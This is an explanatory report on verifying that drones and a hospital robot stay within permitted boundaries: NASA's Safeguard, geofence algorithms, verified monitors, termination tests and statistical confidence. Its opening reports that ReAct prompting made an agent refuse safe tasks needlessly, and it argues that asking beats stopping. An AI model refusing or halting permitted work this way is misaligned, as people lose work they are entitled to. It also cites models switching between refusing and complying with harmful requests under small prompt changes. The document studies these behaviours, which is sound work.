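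Prompting GPT-4o to reason before each action, a method called ReAct, raised average safety from 37.2% to 47.4%. It also caused needless refusals, lowering success on the safe counterparts of the dangerous instructions from 92.6% to 77.1%. The researchers' own system, SafeMindAgent, looks up relevant safety rules and checks the task, the plan and each action against them. It was safe in 71.9% of cases and completed 93.8% of tasks, so more safety doesn't have to mean more refusals. However, the team drew its 300 rules from tasks in the same benchmark. They left those tasks out of the test, but the rules still suited the remaining hazards unusually well. A hospital can apply this approach by writing down the answer each time a question exposes a gap in its rules.

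### Caution, and approval without reading

A cautious default makes sense because a wrong guess can do far more harm than an unnecessary question. But the cautious choice should usually be to ask rather than stop. Suppose 5 of 100 unclear entries are forbidden, and the robot makes the same errors as Claude Opus 5.5 does on single images. With the penalties used earlier, the total would be about 75 if the robot asked whenever it decided not to proceed, about 490 if it stopped instead, and 500 if it always proceeded.

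The objection to asking is that people who receive too many questions approve them without reading. Suppose the robot asks 60 questions a day and the right answer to 58 of them is yes. A nurse who always taps "yes" is right 97% of the time and has little reason to look closely. If the nurse wrongly approves a share *e* of forbidden entries, the expected loss from asking is *q* + *peL*. When *e* is 0.1, stopping becomes better than asking at *p* = 0.45 instead of 0.9. When *e* is 1, asking is always worse than proceeding, because the robot enters anyway after interrupting somebody. Asking also leaves a record that a nurse approved the entry.

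The objection is a good one, but none of the three benchmarks includes a person who answers, so they can't be used to measure how quickly attention fades. The objection is also a reason to ask less often, but it doesn't justify entering without permission. If written rules settled 50 of the 60 questions, the right answer to two of the remaining ten would be no, and the nurse would have a reason to read them. Wording can help too, because the nurse has to make a decision to answer "Which door should I leave this at?" but can answer "May I enter?" with just a tap.

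The hospital could also measure *e* directly by occasionally asking staff whether the robot may enter a room that is plainly off limits, with the robot set to stay out whatever they answer. If staff approve many of these requests, the robot should stop treating a tap as permission and require a badge at the door.

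## How can boundary-keeping be verified?

"The drone will stay inside the site" sounds like a single claim, but it has several parts, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| What has to be true | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The stored boundary matches the real one | Surveys and a record of every change |
| The drone knows where it is | Comparison with an independent position source |
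| The software can tell inside from outside | Mathematical proof and tests of the code |
| The response comes early enough | Calculations checked against measured stops and falls |
| Everything works together in the field | Flight hours and deliberately caused failures |

An operator can have excellent evidence that one part of a boundary-keeping system works and none for another. For example, a proof that the code can tell inside from outside the stored boundary doesn't help if that boundary follows the road and the property ends at the ditch.

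NASA has gathered some evidence for every part through its work on Safeguard, a small unit that tracks a drone's position and can end the flight if the drone is about to leave its area.

### A separate unit with three boundaries

Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues write in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that a typical commercial geofence shares the autopilot's processor and sensors, so a single fault can disable both the geofence and the autopilot. They cite a 2010 test in which a Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington.

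Safeguard has its own software and position sensors. As with other run-time assurance systems, engineers have to examine only this small unit closely, which makes verification cheaper.

Safeguard's hard boundary is the edge of the permitted area. The terminate boundary lies a distance *ε* inside it, where *ε* is the furthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary is further inside, at a distance *ρε* from the hard boundary, where *ρ* is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. At the warning boundary, Safeguard alerts the pilot or autopilot, which can still turn the drone back. At the terminate boundary, it signals a separate mechanism to end the flight.

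Both distances change with the drone's speed and height. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds to hit the ground. The inspection drone, flying at 10 metres per second, would travel 24.7 metres horizontally in that time, so *ε* is 24.7 metres. At 5 metres per second, *ε* is 12.4 metres.

At the higher speed, *ε* is longer than the 17.5 metres the drone needs to react and brake. If its safety filter waited until the last possible moment to brake, Safeguard would already have ended the flight. To stay clear of the terminate boundary, the drone has to start reacting about 30 metres from the hard boundary (a *ρ* of about 1.2). An operator that verified the filter and Safeguard separately could miss this conflict.

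### Checking the map and the position

For the boundary data, NASA borrowed standards that airlines use for navigation databases. These cover accuracy, resolution, completeness, timeliness and format. They also require a record of changes and evidence that nothing has corrupted the data. Dill and colleagues assumed that Safeguard would need the strictest of the three assurance levels.

Such records can show who moved a corner of the fence and whether the file on the drone matches the one the surveyor delivered. Someone still has to compare the map with the ground, because the records can't show whether the surveyor measured the right ditch. In the hospital, that means walking the ward with the robot's map, checking it door by door, and repeating the check after building work.

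*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a version of Safeguard that used two GPS sources for position. It signalled termination if either source failed or if their readings differed too much. The team first mounted the antennas on a tray under the drone. Moving them to the top, where they had a clear view of the sky, greatly reduced the errors in position and altitude. Evidence about the software therefore doesn't apply to a new drone unless somebody also checks the installation.

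Two GPS sources can agree and still be wrong, because a tall building can block or reflect the signals that both depend on. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a design with a second positioning system that uses ground transmitters instead of satellites. This provides a more independent check, but someone has to install the transmitters at each site.

### Inside or outside?

The inside-or-outside test is the easiest part to prove correct, because geometry defines the right answer. Safeguard uses two methods, the ray check described earlier and winding numbers. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) explains the winding-number test in PolyCARP, NASA's collection of polygon algorithms for geofencing.

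The software puts the drone at the centre of a grid, so that a north-south line and an east-west line divide the map into four quadrants. It then follows the fence round and gives each edge a number:

- An edge that starts and ends in the same quadrant counts 0.
- An edge that ends in a neighbouring quadrant counts +1 if it runs anticlockwise around the drone and −1 if it runs clockwise.
- An edge that ends in the opposite quadrant counts +2 or −2, depending on which side of the drone it passes.

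The table shows the result for the 200-metre square site, going round it anticlockwise.

| Edge | Drone at the centre | Drone 50 metres east of the site |
|---|---|---|
| East side | +1 | −1 |
| North side | +1 | 0 |
| West side | +1 | +1 |
| South side | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 0 |

A total of 4 means that the fence goes once round the drone, which is therefore inside. A total of 0 means that the drone is outside. (Titolo and colleagues write that 0 also means inside, which must be a slip.)

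NASA's researchers wrote Safeguard's main functions in the language of a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then proved many of the smaller functions correct, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses an edge. They did not prove the whole ray method correct. Dill and colleagues say doing so would probably amount to proving the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Other researchers have already produced a computer-checked proof of that theorem, so a complete proof of the ray method may be feasible.

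### When rounding changes the answer

These proofs assume exact numbers, but the drone's computer rounds. Suppose an edge runs between opposite quadrants and passes very close to the drone. The software calculates a number whose sign shows which side of the drone the edge is on. If rounding changes the sign, the edge counts −2 instead of +2, the total falls from 4 to 0, and a drone just inside the fence appears to be outside. Rounding can also make a drone just outside the fence appear to be inside.

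With ordinary double-precision numbers, the affected strip is very thin. Titolo and colleagues found that the rounding error in a similar calculation from another aircraft program is at most about 6.5 × 10⁻¹² for inputs between −100 and 100. If the inputs are in metres and the edge is 200 metres long, that error shifts the line by much less than the width of an atom. Storing longitude in single precision creates a much larger error, because neighbouring values at 120 degrees longitude on the equator are about 0.85 metres apart. Titolo and colleagues also warn that numerical errors in a careless implementation can give the wrong answer even far from the fence.

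Their solution is to rewrite the program so that it recognizes doubtful cases. Let *r* be the largest possible rounding error in a calculated value *x*. The original program might take one branch if *x* ≥ 0 and another if *x* < 0. The new program has three possibilities:

- If *x* ≥ *r*, take the first branch.
- If *x* < −*r*, take the second branch.
- Otherwise, return a warning.

The team used a theorem prover to prove that whenever the new program gives an answer, it has taken the same branches as it would have with exact arithmetic. In tests with points very close to a fence, it always returned a warning. As the points got closer, the share of warnings that were unnecessary approached half. These unnecessary warnings have almost no effect in flight, because a drone so close to the fence should have turned back long before. The drone should treat a warning as "outside".

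The proof covers programs with simple comparisons and no loops, so engineers would have to apply the method to one edge at a time. They also need a reliable value for *r*.

NASA tested Safeguard by comparing the finished code with the exact specification on 500 polygons, using 200 test points for each. If the two disagreed about a point, the researchers checked that the point lay very close to an edge. This is good evidence against major coding errors. However, the 100,000 points cover only 500 shapes, so the test could easily miss a fault that appears in one shape in a thousand.

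### Monitors with checked code

A drone may need to monitor its battery, its flight mode and the wind as well as its position. Engineers can write conditions on these in a specialized language and use a compiler to turn them into a monitor. The monitor will be wrong if the engineers write the wrong condition or if the compiler produces code that doesn't match it.

In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) address the second problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Each time Copilot generates a C program, their tool, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove that the program matches the original monitor. The proof must show that the two start in matching states and that, if they match before a step, they still match after it, which means they match for the whole flight.

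The tool found several bugs in Copilot itself. One was in a function that returns the sign of a number. It should return 0 for zero, but the generated code returned 1. A geofence that used this function to work out which side of a line a drone was on could give the wrong answer when the drone was exactly on the line.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to the autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify using the monitors in flight, the team combined CopilotVerifier's proof with measurements of memory use and random tests for crashes.

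The proof still assumes that the C compiler and the code that responds to an alarm work correctly. For calculations with rounded numbers, it shows by default only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. It would therefore miss the rounding problem that Titolo and colleagues address, so a geofence would need both methods.

RTLola, another monitoring language, treats sensor readings as streams of values over time. An engineer might define one stream for the drone's distance from the fence and another for whether that distance is shrinking, then set an alarm for when the drone is close and getting closer. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that RTLola can work out before the flight how many past values such a monitor has to store. Engineers can then check that the monitor will fit in the drone's memory.

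A monitor can also fail because a value it needs isn't available in time. For example, a calculation that runs with every GPS reading might use a wind estimate that arrives only once a second. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn, 2026) describes a checker that rejects a specification with this flaw before the flight. The engineer then has to choose a fallback, such as the last known wind estimate. The checker took about 0.6 seconds to approve an 86-line specification for a four-sided geofence.

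That geofence is nevertheless wrong. It checks for a breach only when the reported GPS error is below a set limit, so a drone with poor reception could leave without an alarm. On one side, the test requires a coordinate to be both below 44.9 and above 64.4. Another side has a similar contradiction, so the alarm can never go off on either. The researchers used the geofence to measure the checker's speed, and these mistakes don't affect that result, but they show that a monitor can be free of runtime errors and still miss breaches on half the fence. Simulating a flight across each side would probably have revealed the problem.

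### Cutting the power for real

NASA first tested Safeguard's detection. Young and colleagues flew a drone back and forth across a virtual boundary while Safeguard only recorded its signals. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another flight, the team simulated a failed autopilot that ignored every warning and kept flying towards a keep-out region. Safeguard's terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the region. This flight tested the signal but didn't test how far a drone travels when it falls.

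Geuther and colleagues made 48 flights totaling four hours, including the tests in which a drone fell. To test flight termination, they gave Safeguard a small explosive cutter that could sever the wire to the motors. In the first six of these tests, the signal only switched on a light, and in the next two it cut a spare wire. They then connected the cutter to the motor power of two drones, intending to fly each one toward the boundary.

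The first termination didn't go as planned. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone shot upwards, then began an emergency landing and drifted towards the boundary in the wind. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first and the drone fell inside the boundary. This was stronger evidence than the planned test would have been, because nobody had arranged the failure. The second flight went to plan, and the drone fell into a net that the team had placed where they expected it to land.

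Both drones travelled further than a simple free-fall calculation predicts, by about 6.1 metres in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Wind was one cause, and the propellers also produce some lift as they slow down. The 6.1 metres is only an estimate, because the crash cut power to Safeguard before it had saved its last data.

Safeguard's settings allow for a burst of acceleration just before the drone loses power. The team set the horizontal acceleration to 2 metres per second squared for the first flight and 4 for the second, but values of 4 and 2 would have matched the actual falls. Safeguard therefore underestimated how far the first drone would travel as it fell, although the drone still stayed inside the boundary.

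The team then proposed adding a fixed buffer of 10 metres to allow for winds of up to 15 knots. One calculation showed that 8.6 metres would be enough, but the worst case in a set of simulated falls needed 10.1 metres, slightly more than the proposed buffer. The team recommended more flights to check the new settings.

### How many hours without a failure?

Two falls can reveal a bad assumption, but they say little about how often a system fails. Suppose a drone leaves its operational volume at random, at an average rate of *λ* times per flight hour. The probability that it flies *T* hours without leaving is

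e^(−*λT*)

If this probability is only 5%, a drone that bad would rarely produce such a clean record. An operator with a clean record can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*. Setting e^(−*λT*) to 0.05 gives

*T* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

The table applies this to the two British containment limits, for operators whose drones each fly 500 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Hours without an exit | One drone | Twenty drones |
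|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 years | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 years | 3 years |

A single exit during the trial would raise the first requirement from 3,000 hours to about 4,700. Safeguard's flights lasted four hours. By the same formula, four hours without an exit would show only that the exit rate is below 0.75 per hour.

The calculation assumes the rate stays the same. Hours flown in calm weather over an open field don't show how the drone behaves in gusts between tanks. A software update may also change the rate, so the operator has to either start counting again or show that the update can't affect containment.

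An independent termination system can greatly reduce the testing needed. At FOCA's assumed rate of one failure in 100 hours, a drone meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the termination system works in at least 99 of every 100 failures. The operator can show this with 95% confidence by completing 299 successful tests in a row, while 29 are enough for the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The operator can run 299 tests without crashing a drone each time by testing the detection and the signal in flight with a light in place of the cutter, as NASA did, and testing the cutters on a bench. But this works only if the fault that sends the drone out of control doesn't also disable the termination system. If both run on the same battery, for example, 299 tests with a full battery don't show what happens when the battery fails.

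NASA's numbers are still far from this. Two successful terminations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Including the eight flights with a light or a spare wire lowers that limit to 26%, but six of those eight didn't test the cutter.

### What simulation adds

A computer that runs 1,000 simulated flights at once can cover 30,000 flight hours in 30 hours. It can also simulate a motor failure or a blocked satellite signal in every flight. Young and colleagues used simulation partly because it isn't practical to terminate many real drone flights. They ran many randomly varied cases for each function they had formally verified.

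A failure in simulation is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can look for the cause and fix it. A clean record is harder to interpret, because it only shows that failures are rare under the winds, sensor errors and faults that the programmers included. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, strayed much further from its path in reality than in simulation.

Geuther and colleagues' simulated falls relied on these assumptions. The team varied the drone's air resistance by 20% in either direction and the wind by 2 knots around its set value, so no number of runs would have tested a stronger gust. They had also adjusted the simulator to match the two real falls, so its agreement with those falls was not independent evidence. Their prediction tool assumed that the drones fell at a constant speed, although they were still gaining speed for much of the way down.

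The best check is to predict the result of a real test before carrying it out. The net in the second termination was a simple example. The inspection drone's operator could predict its stopping distance at several speeds and in several winds, then measure it. If the predictions are accurate, the operator has some reason to trust the simulator in conditions between those tested, but much less reason to trust it in a storm.

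### Boundaries that depend on perception or language

To prove that a program is correct, engineers need an exact definition of the right answer. "Inside this polygon" has one, but nobody can define "a patient's bedroom" in terms of the pixels in a camera image. Engineers can try to prove something narrower, for example that small changes to one particular image never change the model's answer.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that exact verification methods can't handle networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and that they need access to the network's internal values, which a manufacturer may keep secret.

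Levy and Perl propose statistical tests instead. A regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must handle, such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The developer takes images that the network classifies correctly and creates many disturbed versions of each. For each version, software records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. The software then fits a bell curve to these values to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a mistake. Averaging these estimates over many images and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

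The estimates were within 1% of the true values on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But if the 1% means percentage points, as it does in another comparison in the paper, the error could be ten times a limit of 1 in 1,000. The formal guarantee also doesn't hold when the values don't fit a bell curve.

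Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They present this as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate. The method appears unable to verify a limit that low. Under the formula they use for sampling error, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, and even a margin of one in 1,000 would require 2.3 million.

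For the hospital robot, counting mistakes would take less work. If the robot correctly recognizes 3,000 bedroom doors in a row, the 3/*λ* rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. But the images have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from one trip down a corridor are closer to a single test. They also have to resemble what the robot will see later. Levy and Perl's certificate likewise covers only the chosen disturbances, so they suggest a runtime monitor that triggers a fallback in other conditions.

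Language adds another gap, because a tool such as SENTINEL can check a robot's simulated actions against a formula, but no proof can show that the formula is what the nurse meant. Wording can matter too. Levy and Perl cite an earlier finding that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases after minor changes to the prompt. A hospital could test a rule by having staff phrase it in 300 ways. If the model translates all 300 correctly, it probably gets fewer than 1 in 100 similar phrasings wrong.

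The hospital can also reduce how much depends on the model. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to stay out of the area around bed 4, and the robot marks its interpretation of that area on a map. Once the nurse confirms it, the area is an ordinary polygon, and the robot can use the same proved containment test as a drone. The nurse may still approve the wrong shape, but engineers can measure how often that happens. If a porter moves the bed, the proof applies to a polygon in the wrong place, and the robot needs its camera to find the bed again.
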